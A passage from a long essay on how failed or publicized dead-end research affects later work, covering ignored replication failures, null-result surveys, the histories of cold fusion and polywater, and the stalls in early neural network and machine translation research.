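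One likely reason is that few people read replications. Coupé, Logchies and Reed (2024), in *Do Replications Receive Fewer Citations?*, found that 428 replications in economics averaged about 3 citations a year, while the papers they tested averaged 35 a year over the same period. A failure can be made public without reaching the people it concerns. The drug industry has commercial services that pass on such news, but most academic fields have nothing similar.

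Some people hear about a failure and don't accept it, so better publicity would not solve the whole problem. *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result* (Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues, 2021) examined four well-known cases in psychology, including ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource, and facial feedback, the idea that a person's expression affects their emotions. The replications involved many laboratories and 23 to 211 times as many participants as the original studies, and all found effects close to zero.

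Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies in the year before the replication or in the years after it, and recorded whether each citation was favourable. They also tracked citations to everything else published in the same journals and years as the originals, to allow for general trends.

Favourable citations of the facial-feedback study fell from 88 per cent of the total before the replication to 78 per cent afterwards, while unfavourable ones rose from zero to 7 per cent. For the main ego-depletion paper, the favourable share fell only from 79 to 77 per cent. By 2019, 41 per cent of articles that cited the facial-feedback study also cited its replication, up from 13 per cent in the first year measured. For the main ego-depletion paper, that share stayed at about a fifth. At least 88 per cent of the articles citing a less famous ego-depletion study, whose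 procedure the replication had adapted, also mentioned the replication.

In 127 instances, an article cited both the original and the replication, so its authors clearly knew about the failure. In nearly half of these (60), they still cited the original favourably, and about half the time they gave a reason. Of the 58 counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected, 45 were that the replication had used a different method or that the effect appears only under certain conditions.

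That argument can lead to more research, because someone then has to find the right conditions. Of the 45 articles that defended an original study, 25 reported new data. Only a minority came from the original authors or their past collaborators, so the defenders were not just people protecting their own work. The premise that groups hear and believe a report has two parts, and in psychology each often failed.

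There is some evidence of a slower response. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (2023) covers 228 papers that failed to replicate, a larger sample than in the earlier work. It estimates an average citation loss of 14 per cent over 14 years, which grows over time but is far from abandonment. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had only about a year of data after some of their replications, which would be too short to detect a gradual decline.

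The response may have been weak partly because some researchers already expected the failures. Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes in prediction markets and were good at picking out the findings that would fail. Researchers inclined to leave a line of work because of doubtful evidence may already have done so.

### Why citations are a weak measure of work

People cite papers for many reasons other than continuing the research. A third of the articles that Hardwicke and colleagues read were reviews, commentaries and other pieces with no empirical data. Researchers can keep citing an idea in introductions and literature reviews for years after most laboratories have stopped testing it. Publication is also slow, so a 2019 paper that cites the idea may report an experiment that finished before the researchers could have heard about the failure.

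Citations can also fall while the research continues. Azoulay and colleagues warn that authors sometimes leave out earlier work to make their own look more original, and that editors may be less likely to object if the missing papers are closely related to a retracted one. Such omissions could account for some of the 6 per cent decline in citations around retractions.

Citation counts may miss deterrence when it is complete. In *The benefits of sharing null results*, a report on a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, a materials scientist describes publishing data which showed that one area of research on removing sulphur from coal rested on false positives. The scientist says that research in the area "essentially ceased" and that the paper received few citations because nobody was left to cite it. This is one person's recollection, but a paper could plausibly end a line of research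 and still look ignored if judged by its citations.

Researchers can report in surveys on projects they never carried out. Of the 11,069 who responded to a Springer Nature survey, 13 per cent said they had at some point cancelled planned research to avoid duplicating a null result, and 27 per cent had changed their plans for the same reason. A third said that a null result had inspired later research. The survey report acknowledges that people who care about null results were probably more likely to answer. Researchers who cancelled an experiment may also have stayed in the same line of research.

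The survey also asked 1,228 authors who had published a null result in a journal what had happened afterwards, and 28 per cent said that publishing it had prevented unnecessary duplication. Authors are not well placed to know this, because most people who drop a plan after reading a paper have no reason to tell its author. Some may occasionally hear from someone who cancelled a study, as one engineer in Finland did. The true share could be higher, or it could be lower if some authors only assumed that their paper had this effect.

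Publishing a null result also inspired another researcher to try to reproduce the work, according to 17 per cent of the same authors. Such attempts are useful scrutiny for an honest author, but they could expose a false dead end.

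## Stigmatized claims: cold fusion and polywater

The stigma of an ordinary retraction seems to drive some academics out of neighbouring research, even though most retractions embarrass only a few people, whereas cold fusion embarrassed a whole field. Within about a year of its announcement in 1989 it was widely seen as bad science, and most researchers left. Some stayed, and three decades later government agencies in Europe and North America were funding related work again. Interest in polywater, a supposed new form of water that excited chemists around 1970, collapsed even faster and never recovered.

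### From announcement to rejection

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei and releases energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so researchers usually heat them to millions of degrees to make them collide hard enough to fuse. On 23 March 1989, at a press conference at the University of Utah, the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons said they had achieved fusion on a tabletop. They had run a current through heavy water, which contains deuterium in place of ordinary hydrogen, so that deuterium soaked into a palladium electrode. They claimed hundreds of times more heat than chemistry could account for, as Greshko recounts in *Cold fusion remains elusive* (2019).

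Laboratories around the world rushed to repeat the experiment, and most found neither the heat nor many neutrons. Physicists also noticed that radiation was missing. About half of ordinary deuterium fusion reactions give off a neutron, so each watt of fusion heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second. Hans-Stephan Bosch, a fusion physicist at the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics, told Greshko that researchers there could not confirm the claim, so they published their work and "closed the topic". His impression is that most physicists and chemists did the same.

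On 1 May, less than six weeks after the press conference, Steven Koonin and Nathan Lewis of Caltech attacked the claim at a session of the American Physical Society in Baltimore. Lewis argued that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the heat measurements, that the palladium might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that Fleischmann and Pons had run too few controls. David Goodstein, a Caltech physicist who wrote about the affair in 1994, thought this session ended cold fusion as mainstream science.

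Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue in *Gatekeeping*, a history of the episode, that the end was less abrupt than that. They are participants who favour the field. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team in a US government programme on this research, and Price is a philosopher who has long argued that scientists dismissed cold fusion too hastily. They cite a workshop in October 1989, co-sponsored by the National Science Foundation, where sceptics and advocates went through the data together. Its two chairs said afterwards that faulty equipment or human error could not explain the effects.

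A US Department of Energy panel took a more negative view in November. It found no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy, and advised against special funding or new research centres. It also noted that this kind of fusion would contradict everything physicists had learned about nuclear reactions in half a century. But the panel was sympathetic to modest support for careful experiments within existing programmes.

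One of the panel's chairs, Norman Ramsey, had just won a Nobel Prize and threatened to resign unless the report began with a more cautious preamble. In the preamble, Ramsey pointed out that even the strongest advocates agreed the experiment worked only some of the time, for unknown reasons, so they could dismiss any good experiment that found nothing as one of the times it hadn't worked. The other chair, John Huizenga, thought the preamble weakened the report but was pleased that the panel had kept its statement about nuclear physics.

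Editors at *Nature* were harsher. In April 1989 the journal's editor, John Maddox, called the Utah result unsupported by the evidence and most likely an artefact, and a year later he published a "Farewell (Not Fond) to Cold Fusion". David Lindley, another editor there, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have finished cold fusion sooner, an unusually open recommendation of stigma as a deterrent.

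Messinger and colleagues object that most of the "failed replications" were not true replications, because Fleischmann and Pons had left out essential details, such as exactly how they prepared the palladium. The two chemists reportedly saw excess heat in only 10 to 20 per cent of their electrodes, and a well-known failed attempt at MIT tested just one. Even if the claim were true, a single electrode would show nothing 80 to 90 per cent of the time, so the MIT result was only weak evidence against it. Fifty properly prepared electrodes that all failed would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that happening if the claim were true would be at most about 0.5 per cent (0.9^50).

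Advocates can always question whether the electrodes were properly prepared. Sceptics answer that people who announce a discovery must describe it well enough for others to repeat it. Maddox complained about the missing details and controls within five weeks of the press conference.

### How quickly people stopped publishing

Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted the publications on both topics, using specialist bibliographies:

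| Year | Polywater publications | Year | Cold fusion publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 55 | 1989 | 246 |
| 1970 | 132 | 1990 | 320 |
| 1971 | 129 | 1991 | 177 |
| 1972 | 56 | 1992 | 96 |
| 1973 | 13 | 1993 | 96 |
| 1974 | 5 | 1994 | 65 |
| After 1974 | None | 2001 | 20 |

The number of cold fusion papers peaked in 1990, after the physicists' session and the government report. Researchers may still have heeded the verdict, because papers take months to appear and the counts include both papers that supported cold fusion and papers that reported failure, like the one from Bosch's institute. By 1992 the total had fallen by 70 per cent.

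Publications on polywater fell to 4 per cent of their peak in four years, while those on cold fusion took eleven years to fall to 6 per cent. Ackermann chose 2001 as an arbitrary end date so that both topics would cover 13 years, and notes that people were still publishing on cold fusion under other names.

These figures probably overstate how much cold fusion work ended. Journal articles make up 96 per cent of the publications counted, but many of the remaining researchers were presenting results at their own conferences. Goodstein claimed in 1994 that refereed journals almost never printed cold fusion papers. That seems exaggerated, since Ackermann found 60 papers from 1993 in journals covered by the Science Citation Index, though some of them may have been critical.

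### Why polywater ended and cold fusion did not

The Soviet chemists Nikolai Fedyakin and Boris Deryagin reported from 1962 onwards that water condensed in very thin glass tubes had strange properties. Few people elsewhere paid attention until 1969, when an American group said it had confirmed the discovery. Chemists then traced the strange properties to impurities, including material dissolved from the glass and, in some samples, a substance very like human sweat. Deryagin accepted in 1973 that impurities were responsible. Most researchers had left the field by then, so the chemical analyses probably did more than his concession to drive them away.

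Polywater therefore ended with an accepted account of the error, and doubters could test their own samples for contamination. Cold fusion's critics had several plausible explanations for the heat, but they couldn't establish which, if any, applied to the Utah experiments. Advocates could answer these explanations one at a time. In December 1993 Franco Scaramuzzi, an Italian physicist who worked on cold fusion, told colleagues in Rome that new experiments had dealt with all of Lewis's criticisms. He also reported that excess heat appeared almost every time once the palladium held more than 0.85 deuterium atoms per palladium atom. True or not, this claim gave believers an explanation for the earlier failures and something to try next.

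The hoped-for payoff from cold fusion was also enormous. If an idea might be worth $1 trillion, a one-in-100,000 chance of success is enough to justify a $10 million test, at least on a simple calculation of expected value. Polywater promised nothing comparable. The size of the potential payoff helps explain why people from outside the field kept arriving. The Japanese businessman Hideki Yoshino, for example, began looking for a new source of clean energy after the Fukushima nuclear accident and founded the cold fusion company Clean Planet in 2012. But the payoff matters only while some chance of success remains. If someone had traced the Utah results to an ordinary cause, as polywater was traced to sweat, the value of cheap energy would have been irrelevant.

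The researchers who stayed also renamed the subject low-energy nuclear reactions, or LENR, and built a community with its own conferences and journals. David Kaiser, a historian of science at MIT, described it to Greshko as "a kind of shadow community". It gave people an audience after they had lost their old one, which probably helps explain why work continued for decades. It can't explain why they stayed in the first place, because their refusal to leave created the community.

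Two cases are too few to measure how much each of these differences contributed. Cheap equipment cannot be the difference, because polywater research also needed little more than glass tubes. The account of the error is still the most convincing explanation, because without it a large potential payoff or a loyal community could have sustained hope.

This makes it harder to deter others with a false dead end. A detailed explanation of why the idea cannot work would be more persuasive than a bare report of failure. But if the idea does work, the explanation must contain an error, and the people most interested in the idea are the most likely to check the explanation.

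### The reputation trap

In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, Price (2022) calls cold fusion's position a "reputation trap". Outsiders avoid the subject for fear that its reputation will damage their own, and people already inside can't argue their way out because nobody takes them seriously. Goodstein saw this happen at Scaramuzzi's talk in Rome, where the senior professors listened politely and left feeling sorry that such a fine scientist had not given up the obsession.

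In 2009 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, a physicist and university administrator in Missouri, to inspect a cold fusion laboratory in Israel. He came back convinced that the excess heat was real. A prominent professor then phoned him in anger and refused to go through the data, saying that better physicists had already done so and found nothing.

This kind of stigma reduces scrutiny of a field as well as work in it. The outsiders best able to find mistakes don't look for them, and Goodstein observed that cold fusion researchers tended to accept one another's results at face value, for fear of giving their critics more to attack. Cranks then flourished, which gave serious scientists another reason to stay away.

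Price's experience illustrates the risk. In 2011 Price bet a physicist friend a dinner on the E-Cat, a supposed cold fusion reactor built by the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi. By 2015 Price thought fraud or a large measurement error looked increasingly unlikely, and cited tests by Swedish and Italian physicists and reports of a one-megawatt trial in Florida. In 2026, Messinger and colleagues, including Price, still described a working reactor as something a company might release one day. The sceptics appear to have been right about the E-Cat, but it might have lost its supporters sooner if more independent laboratories had been willing to test it.

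Whether the stigma was justified is a separate question. Messinger and colleagues argue that the more the world would lose by wrongly dismissing an idea, the stronger the evidence against it should be, and that losing clean, abundant energy would have been a great loss. One can reply that this rule would protect any idea with a grand enough promise, and there are far more of those than anyone can test. Price quotes a funding application in which the applicants concede part of this point, acknowledging that most fringe proposals in the history of science were never vindicated.

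Sceptics can also point to the results. When the Department of Energy asked 18 reviewers to assess cold fusion again in 2004, only a third were at least somewhat convinced that there was evidence of nuclear reactions. In a 2016 editorial, *New Scientist* still found no compelling reason to think that cold fusion would work, and suggested leaving it to investors who could afford to lose their money.

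### Google's confidential programme

By then, Google had already begun a programme on cold fusion, also known as low-energy nuclear reactions (LENR). Matt Trevithick, a programme manager there, had worked for a firm that assisted LENR research and felt that scientists had judged cold fusion too quickly. In April 2015 he invited a group of researchers to Google's campus in California without telling them why. The programme grew to about 30 scientists at institutions including MIT, the University of British Columbia and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Google spent $10 million on it over four years.

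According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), the public did not know about the Google-funded cold fusion research until May 2019, and even some members of Curtis Berlinguette's research group were unaware of it. Berlinguette, a chemist, headed the work in British Columbia. In *The Thunderbird Reactor*, he and his colleagues explain that they kept a low profile to avoid distractions and wanted to check their results thoroughly before publishing.

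This is a clear case of hidden continuation. The team published papers during those years on subjects such as how hydrogen enters palladium, which chemists study for many other reasons. Someone searching the journals for cold fusion in 2018 would probably not have guessed that a major company was investigating it at several leading laboratories.

Google's team eventually revealed its work and its negative results. A group that had succeeded might have kept quiet for longer. Michael McKubre, an electrochemist who spent decades in the field, wrote that experimenters and backers with strong positive results were very reluctant to discuss them in public. Ventura's *Cold Fusion & LENR: Navy & NASA Investigations* (2026) reports that three US Navy laboratories also pursued the subject, but the article appeared on a website sympathetic to fringe science and relies on a long-standing participant.

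The Google team ran three main sets of experiments:

- They tried to pack palladium with deuterium beyond the threshold at which advocates expected heat (about 0.875 deuterium atoms per palladium atom). They exceeded it only twice in several dozen tests.
- They built unusually precise instruments for measuring heat and tested 420 samples of nickel powder in hydrogen. None gave evidence of excess heat.
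- They repeated an experiment from the 1990s that had reportedly produced tritium, a by-product of fusion, and found no increase.

Berlinguette, Munday and colleagues wrote in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (*Nature*, 2019) that their efforts had "yet to yield any evidence" of the effect. But they had so rarely reached the conditions in which advocates expected fusion that they thought scientists might have dismissed it prematurely. A sceptic would recognise this as the same escape route that Ramsey had described 30 years earlier.

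### New money after a null result

The 2019 article reported another publicized failure, by a better-funded team than almost any before it, but more public money followed. In 2020 the European Union began funding two projects. HERMES received almost €4 million to study deuterium in palladium, and CleanHME received €5.7 million to develop a theory of energy from hydrogen and metals and to build a compact test reactor. Berlinguette's laboratory had Canadian federal funding from 2020 to 2022. In 2022 ARPA-E, an agency of the US Department of Energy that backs risky energy research, launched a programme that gave about $10 million to eight projects.

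Messinger and colleagues credit Google with making the subject respectable enough to fund. The best evidence is the EU's public description of HERMES, which mentions that Google had been paying for cold fusion experiments since 2015. The description of CleanHME that Messinger and colleagues quote doesn't mention Google, and both EU projects began so soon after the *Nature* article that some of the planning may have preceded it. Still, the null result did not deter the funders. Readers of the article learned that cold fusion had failed again, but also that Google and several respected laboratories had thought it worth trying, which may have influenced them more.

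ARPA-E gave its own reason, a stalemate in which researchers could not get money without convincing results, or convincing results without money. It acknowledged that after more than 30 years nobody had a widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. Its programme therefore gave priority to measuring radiation, which would be direct evidence of a nuclear reaction, over measuring small amounts of heat. The programme aimed to produce a repeatable experiment or rule the phenomenon out.

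### What the experiments of 2025 and 2026 found

In August 2025 Berlinguette's group published a positive result in *Nature* (Chen, Maiwald and colleagues, 2025, *Electrochemical loading enhances deuterium fusion rates in a metal target*). The group used a small particle accelerator to fire deuterium ions into one side of a palladium target. Some of the ions fused with deuterium already in the metal, and the group counted the neutrons. Once the count levelled off, they switched on an electrochemical cell that pushed more deuterium into the palladium from the other side. The fusion rate rose by 15 per cent, with an uncertainty of about 2 percentage points.

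The accelerator caused the fusion by driving deuterium ions into the palladium at 30,000 volts, which gave them roughly a million times the energy of a particle at room temperature. Physicists have produced fusion by firing deuterium at deuterium since 1934. Chen and colleagues newly found that electrochemistry could increase the fusion rate by supplying more deuterium for the ions to hit. They did not find that deuterium fuses in palladium without a beam, which is what Fleischmann and Pons had claimed.

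The apparatus produced about a billionth of a watt of fusion power from 15 watts of input, according to a press summary from Nature Asia, so it was not a net source of energy. Jennifer Dionne, a materials scientist at Stanford, told Physics World for *Electrochemical loading boosts deuterium fusion in a palladium target* (2025) that the result was "either completely obvious or completely counter-intuitive", depending on how one looked at it.

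In July 2026, Karahadian, Colborne and colleagues reported a stranger result in *Enhanced nuclear fusion in the sub-keV energy regime*. They fired much slower deuterium ions into palladium and titanium foils. Two of the team, Jeremy Munday and Thomas Schenkel, had worked on Google's programme, during which Schenkel's group had already seen fusion at low energies 100 to 160 times more often than expected. In theory, fusion should become exponentially rarer as the ions slow down, but below about 2,000 electronvolts the rate stayed roughly level. At 250 electronvolts, the lowest energy tested, it was more than 10^18 times what theory predicts for bare nuclei.

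That factor is so large mainly because the predicted rate is almost zero. The actual counts were tiny. The weakest signals were about one proton every ten hours, 15 times the background of about 0.007 an hour. The runs at these energies lasted 12 to 24 hours, so the weakest points seem to rest on one to three protons each. The overall levelling-off is better supported, because it appeared at several energies and in both metals, with and without electrochemical loading.

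Karahadian and colleagues also ran the electrochemical cell with the beam switched off, a setup much closer to the 1989 experiment, and detected nothing above background. They add that fusion rates in solids are not currently relevant to energy production.

*Thermal deuteron-deuteron fusion in metallic targets* (2026) reports a similar levelling-off in palladium, zirconium and titanium, with a bolder interpretation. The protons had the energy expected if the fusing nuclei were almost at rest, which might mean that deuterium already in the metal was fusing with itself. If other laboratories confirmed that, it would bring the work closer to the original claim. But the beam was on throughout, and the detector could not cleanly separate these protons from those the beam produced directly.

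So sceptics can fairly say that the central claim of 1989 is still unsupported, while advocates can say that physicists have found something unexpected in an area many of them avoided. The stigma has certainly weakened. Berkeley Lab (2026) now openly promotes a method for producing fusion inside metals at ambient temperature, triggered by particles from a radioactive source.

It is harder to tell whether the stigma delayed these findings. Members of Google's team told Greshko that much of the basic science had probably gone undone because of its association with cold fusion. But in 2002 Jirohta Kasagi and colleagues in Japan published a paper in a mainstream physics journal on strongly enhanced fusion in metals under a low-energy beam. So some researchers were working openly on the question while cold fusion's reputation was at its worst, and the difficulty of detecting one proton every ten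 hours may have slowed progress as much as the stigma did.

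## Funding loss and delay: early neural networks and machine translation

Neural networks are a better case for measuring delay than cold fusion, where nobody has shown that there was a discovery to delay. Most American researchers gave up on neural networks in the 1960s, and only a few people worked on them for the next 15 years or so, but the idea turned out to be good. Machine translation has a similar history. In both fields, US government funding largely stopped around the time of a famous negative verdict, and people often assume that the verdict ended the work.

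### What a single layer cannot compute

A neural network consists of simple units joined by weighted connections. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, a network that learned to sort images into categories. It had a grid of light sensors (the "retina"), a layer of units that each received signals from some of the sensors, and an output unit. Whenever the output was wrong, the machine adjusted the weights leading into the output unit. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of those weights gave all the right answers, this procedure would find one in a finite number of steps.

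For some tasks no such setting exists. The simplest example is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the inputs have weights a and b and the output unit has threshold t. Then:

- inputs (0, 0) must give 0, so 0 ≤ t
- inputs (1, 0) must give 1, so a > t
- inputs (0, 1) must give 1, so b > t
- inputs (1, 1) must give 0, so a + b ≤ t

The second and third conditions imply that a + b is more than 2t. Since t is not negative, a + b must also be more than t, which contradicts the fourth condition, so training cannot find values that satisfy all the conditions.

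One extra unit solves the problem. Put a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output, with weights of 1 and a threshold of 1.5, so that it fires only when both inputs are 1. Then give the output unit a weight of 1 from each input, −2 from the hidden unit, and a threshold of 0.5:

| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
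| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

These weights are easy to choose by hand. Getting a network with two layers of adjustable weights to learn them was hard, because it isn't obvious which hidden unit caused a wrong output. Researchers knew this long before 1969. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who interviewed many of the people involved, quotes a 1961 review in which J. K. Hawkins used XOR to explain the limits of a single layer (Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*). Hawkins added that several layers could compute any function, but that nobody had found a general way to train the intermediate ones.

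### What Minsky and Papert proved, and what they guessed

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert worked at MIT on symbolic AI, a rival approach in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, they analysed single-layer machines in which each unit below the output receives only part of the input grid. They proved that, as the grid grows, such machines cannot perform two tasks by combining small pieces of local evidence, because some units would need input from more and more of the grid. The tasks are parity, deciding whether the number of black squares is odd or even, and connectedness, deciding whether a figure is all in one piece.

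One of their proofs about connectedness relies on XOR. It uses a figure with three long horizontal bars, one above another. At each end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top or the bottom one. All three bars are connected when exactly one stroke goes to the bottom, which is the XOR condition. If both strokes go to the same bar, the other outer bar is loose.

If no unit receives input from both ends, the perceptron can only add the evidence from the left end to the evidence from the right. Moving either stroke alone must push the total over the threshold. Moving both pushes it higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the resulting figure, which is in two pieces, as connected.

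Minsky and Papert pointed out that an ordinary computer program could do both tasks easily. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, accepted the mathematics but disagreed about how much it mattered. He replied in 1970 that people can't do the tasks at a glance either. Nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or an even number of dots, and Rosenblatt was trying to imitate human perception.

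Minsky and Papert had no such theorem for networks with several trainable layers. They offered their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", called the question an important research problem, and allowed that somebody might find a powerful learning theorem. Many readers treated the proof and the guess as one result and concluded that neural networks in general were hopeless. Papert complained in 1988 that AI researchers had used the book as proof that such networks were "universally bad".

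Minsky and Papert were not neutral, since they said they wrote *Perceptrons* partly because they thought work on neural networks was wasting money and research effort. In 1981 Minsky told an interviewer that several thousand papers on perceptrons had appeared before the book "put a stop to those".

### Who had left before the book appeared

Minsky's remark is the popular account in its simplest form. If it were right, groups should have been active until 1969 and then left, citing the theorems as their reason. Olazaran argues instead that most of the field had already left, and that symbolic AI had won over the most important funder, the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). If so, departures should track changes in funding. A more technical explanation is that researchers left because they couldn't train networks with several layers, and came back once somebody could. In that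 case, each group should have left when it ran out of ideas, and researchers should have returned soon after a training method appeared.

Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford left neural network research around 1965 or 1966. They had built a successful single-layer machine and wanted to train a second layer, but Widrow recalled that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Meanwhile, their learning rule worked very well in jam-resistant antennas, and later in modems and telephone echo cancellers. Widrow considered *Perceptrons* good mathematics but largely irrelevant, because it dealt with simpler machines than the ones his group had studied.

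A group under Charles Rosen at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) gave up at about the same time. Their funding was running out, and they had not found a way to train more than one layer either. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Rosen then took up to two years to persuade ARPA to pay for a mobile robot, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked the group's background in perceptrons.

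Rosenblatt stayed in the field. When he died in a boating accident in 1971, he was working on a perceptron that would see, hear and speak. His main supporter, the Office of Naval Research, typically had $40,000 to $50,000 for a project, whereas ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at the naval office, told Olazaran that well before Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* came out, Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money.

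| Date | Event | Explanation it favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Hawkins describes multilayer training as unsolved | Technical failure |
| 1965–66 | Widrow's group moves to antennas | Technical failure and a better alternative |
| 1966 | SRI's money runs out and the group joins symbolic AI | Money, technical failure and a rival approach |
| 1969 | Minsky and Papert publish *Perceptrons* | |
| 1970 | A new law ties Pentagon research money to military needs | Money |
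| 1970–72 | Minsky and a Harvard committee show little interest in a method for training several layers | Disbelief, possibly strengthened by the book |
| 1985–86 | Researchers publish working training methods and the field grows | Technical failure, now solved |

These dates rule out the simplest version of the popular account. A weaker version survives, because Minsky had criticised perceptrons in print in 1961 and had advised SRI as a consultant, and many of the book's arguments were already well known by the mid-1960s. They could have influenced people who left before 1969. But Widrow and the SRI researchers mostly remembered being stuck, not losing an argument. (They were speaking more than 20 years later, when multilayer training was famous as the problem someone else had solved.)

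Olazaran also starts from the theory that a scientific controversy produces the technical superiority of one side, so that superiority can't explain who wins. This leads him to emphasize allies and money. His own interviewees give more weight to technical difficulty, which seems to be the best explanation of why they left.

The book may have mattered more in keeping people away. Stephen Grossberg, who worked on neural networks as a professor at MIT from 1967 to 1975, later wrote of its "dampening effects" on everyone in the field, and of Minsky and Papert's hostility to the work.

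### Who continued in the 1970s

Minsky said in 1981 that ten years had passed without another significant paper on the subject. It may have looked that way to researchers in symbolic AI, but several groups had been publishing steadily. Olazaran lists Christoph von der Malsburg, David Willshaw, Teuvo Kohonen, Igor Aleksander and Geoffrey Hinton in Europe, Kunihiko Fukushima and Shun-ichi Amari in Japan, and Grossberg, James Anderson, Michael Arbib, Jack Cowan and Leon Cooper in the United States. Europe had a larger share of the work than in the early 1960s.

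Much of this research belonged to neuroscience or psychology. Von der Malsburg and Willshaw, for example, modelled how nerve connections form ordered maps, while Anderson and Kohonen worked on memories that recall a whole pattern from part of it. When James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council in 1973, he gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI. These researchers worked openly, but anyone who judged the field by the work of the leading American AI laboratories would have missed most of them.

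The missing training method also turned up early. It is now known as backpropagation, and it depends on replacing each unit's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight causes a small change in the final error. The chain rule of calculus then gives each weight's share of the blame. For a weight w leading into a hidden unit h, which feeds an output y with error E:

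∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂y × ∂y/∂h × ∂h/∂w

If there are several outputs, the computer adds up these products. It starts from the error at the output and works backwards, reusing each layer's results for the layer before it, so one backward pass covers every weight. It then changes each weight slightly to reduce the error and repeats the process with new examples.

Engineers in control theory had used similar mathematics since the 1950s. Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, saw its use for neural networks and took the idea to Minsky in 1970 or 1971, explaining that it got around the conclusions of *Perceptrons*. By Werbos's account, Minsky told him it wasn't promising. Minsky later told Olazaran that he remembered the idea but had not considered it practical, because it learned slowly and he expected it to get stuck at settings that were better than their neighbours but not the best available.

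In 1972 Werbos wrote a 20-page paper on training a multilayer perceptron. His thesis committee thought it too slight for a doctorate, so he applied the method to political forecasting instead and finished in 1974. In 1981 he again proposed using the method in neural networks, and he says an official turned the proposal down.

In 1979 Hinton and Anderson organized a small meeting in California for people who had been doing similar work without knowing much about one another. A research group formed in San Diego two years later. In 1985 Hinton and two colleagues described a network that could train its hidden units, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published their version of backpropagation. Rumelhart said he had never heard of Werbos until well after the paper came out. The method spread within a few years, and Minsky and Papert's renewed criticism in 1988 had little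 effect.

Olazaran suggests that *Perceptrons* helped the revival by making it obvious which problem to solve. If so, a well-explained verdict is an imperfect deterrent, because stubborn researchers can learn where to start from the same explanation that persuades most others to leave.

### Estimating the delay

Seventeen years passed between *Perceptrons* and the 1986 paper, but the book can't be responsible for all of them, because in 1969 nobody in the field yet had a method for training multilayer networks. A better starting point for measuring the delay is Werbos's 1972 paper. If his readers had been enthusiastic, and it had taken another three to five years to produce convincing demonstrations and attract other researchers, the revival might have begun between 1975 and 1977. On those assumptions, the delay was about ten years.

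The delay caused by publicized dead ends in neural network research could have been much shorter if computers were the real obstacle. Minsky said the computers of 1970 were perhaps too slow and expensive. Papert thought the demonstrations of the 1980s could have been done "in 1970 with ease", but he was arguing that they were toys, so he had a reason to stress how small they were.

Papert was surely right about the smallest demonstrations. A network can learn XOR from its four examples in hundreds or thousands of passes, which a computer of 1970 could have finished in minutes. The case is less clear for larger networks. TD-Gammon, a program from the early 1990s that taught itself to play backgammon at nearly the level of the best humans, took roughly 2 × 10^13 arithmetic operations to train. The CDC 7600, the fastest computer on the market in 1970, cost about $5 million and in practice managed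 about 10 million operations a second, so it would have needed about 23 days to do the same training.

With the price of that machine spread over five years, 23 days of its time comes to about $63,000, before staff and electricity. That is more than a typical project grant from the Office of Naval Research, but well within what ARPA was giving to symbolic AI. It also pays for only one training run, and researchers usually need many to find a design that works. Special hardware might have been cheaper. Magnetic-core circuits could switch about 10,000 times a second, so a machine that updated 10,000 weights in parallel could in principle have trained TD-Gammon in two or three days. But nobody had built one that could do backpropagation, and building it would have been a large engineering project.

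So slow computers don't explain why nobody demonstrated multilayer training on small problems in the 1970s, though they help explain why such demonstrations might not have led to much. A reasonable range for the delay is zero to about 14 years, with five to ten the most plausible. This estimate covers the delay from the general loss of confidence in neural networks, which the book only partly caused.

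Werbos, who did not belong to any of the established groups, had the method within about three years of the book. With so few people left in the field, the earlier calculation of the delay caused by researchers leaving would predict a longer wait. The delay came afterwards, because hardly anyone was left to take up the method.

### The ALPAC report on machine translation

In October 1963, the US agencies funding machine translation research, including the Department of Defense and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for an advisory committee. The Academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The committee concluded in *Language and Machines* (1966) that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

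The committee based its conclusion on quality, cost and need. In one study of physics texts translated from Russian, people who read the raw machine output scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension and were 21 per cent slower than those who read a human translation. Having a person correct the output helped, but the Air Force's corrected translations cost $36 per 1,000 words, compared with $33 from outside human translators. There was also no shortage of translators. About 500 had registered for work in Washington, where the employment service had no full-time vacancies for them.

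This was a judgement about value to one customer. The committee thought it wise to continue the research "in the name of science", and did not say that machine translation was impossible. It also recommended support for computational linguistics, the wider study of language with computers. A covering letter shows that another Academy committee had feared that agencies would cut that funding too if they read the report by itself.

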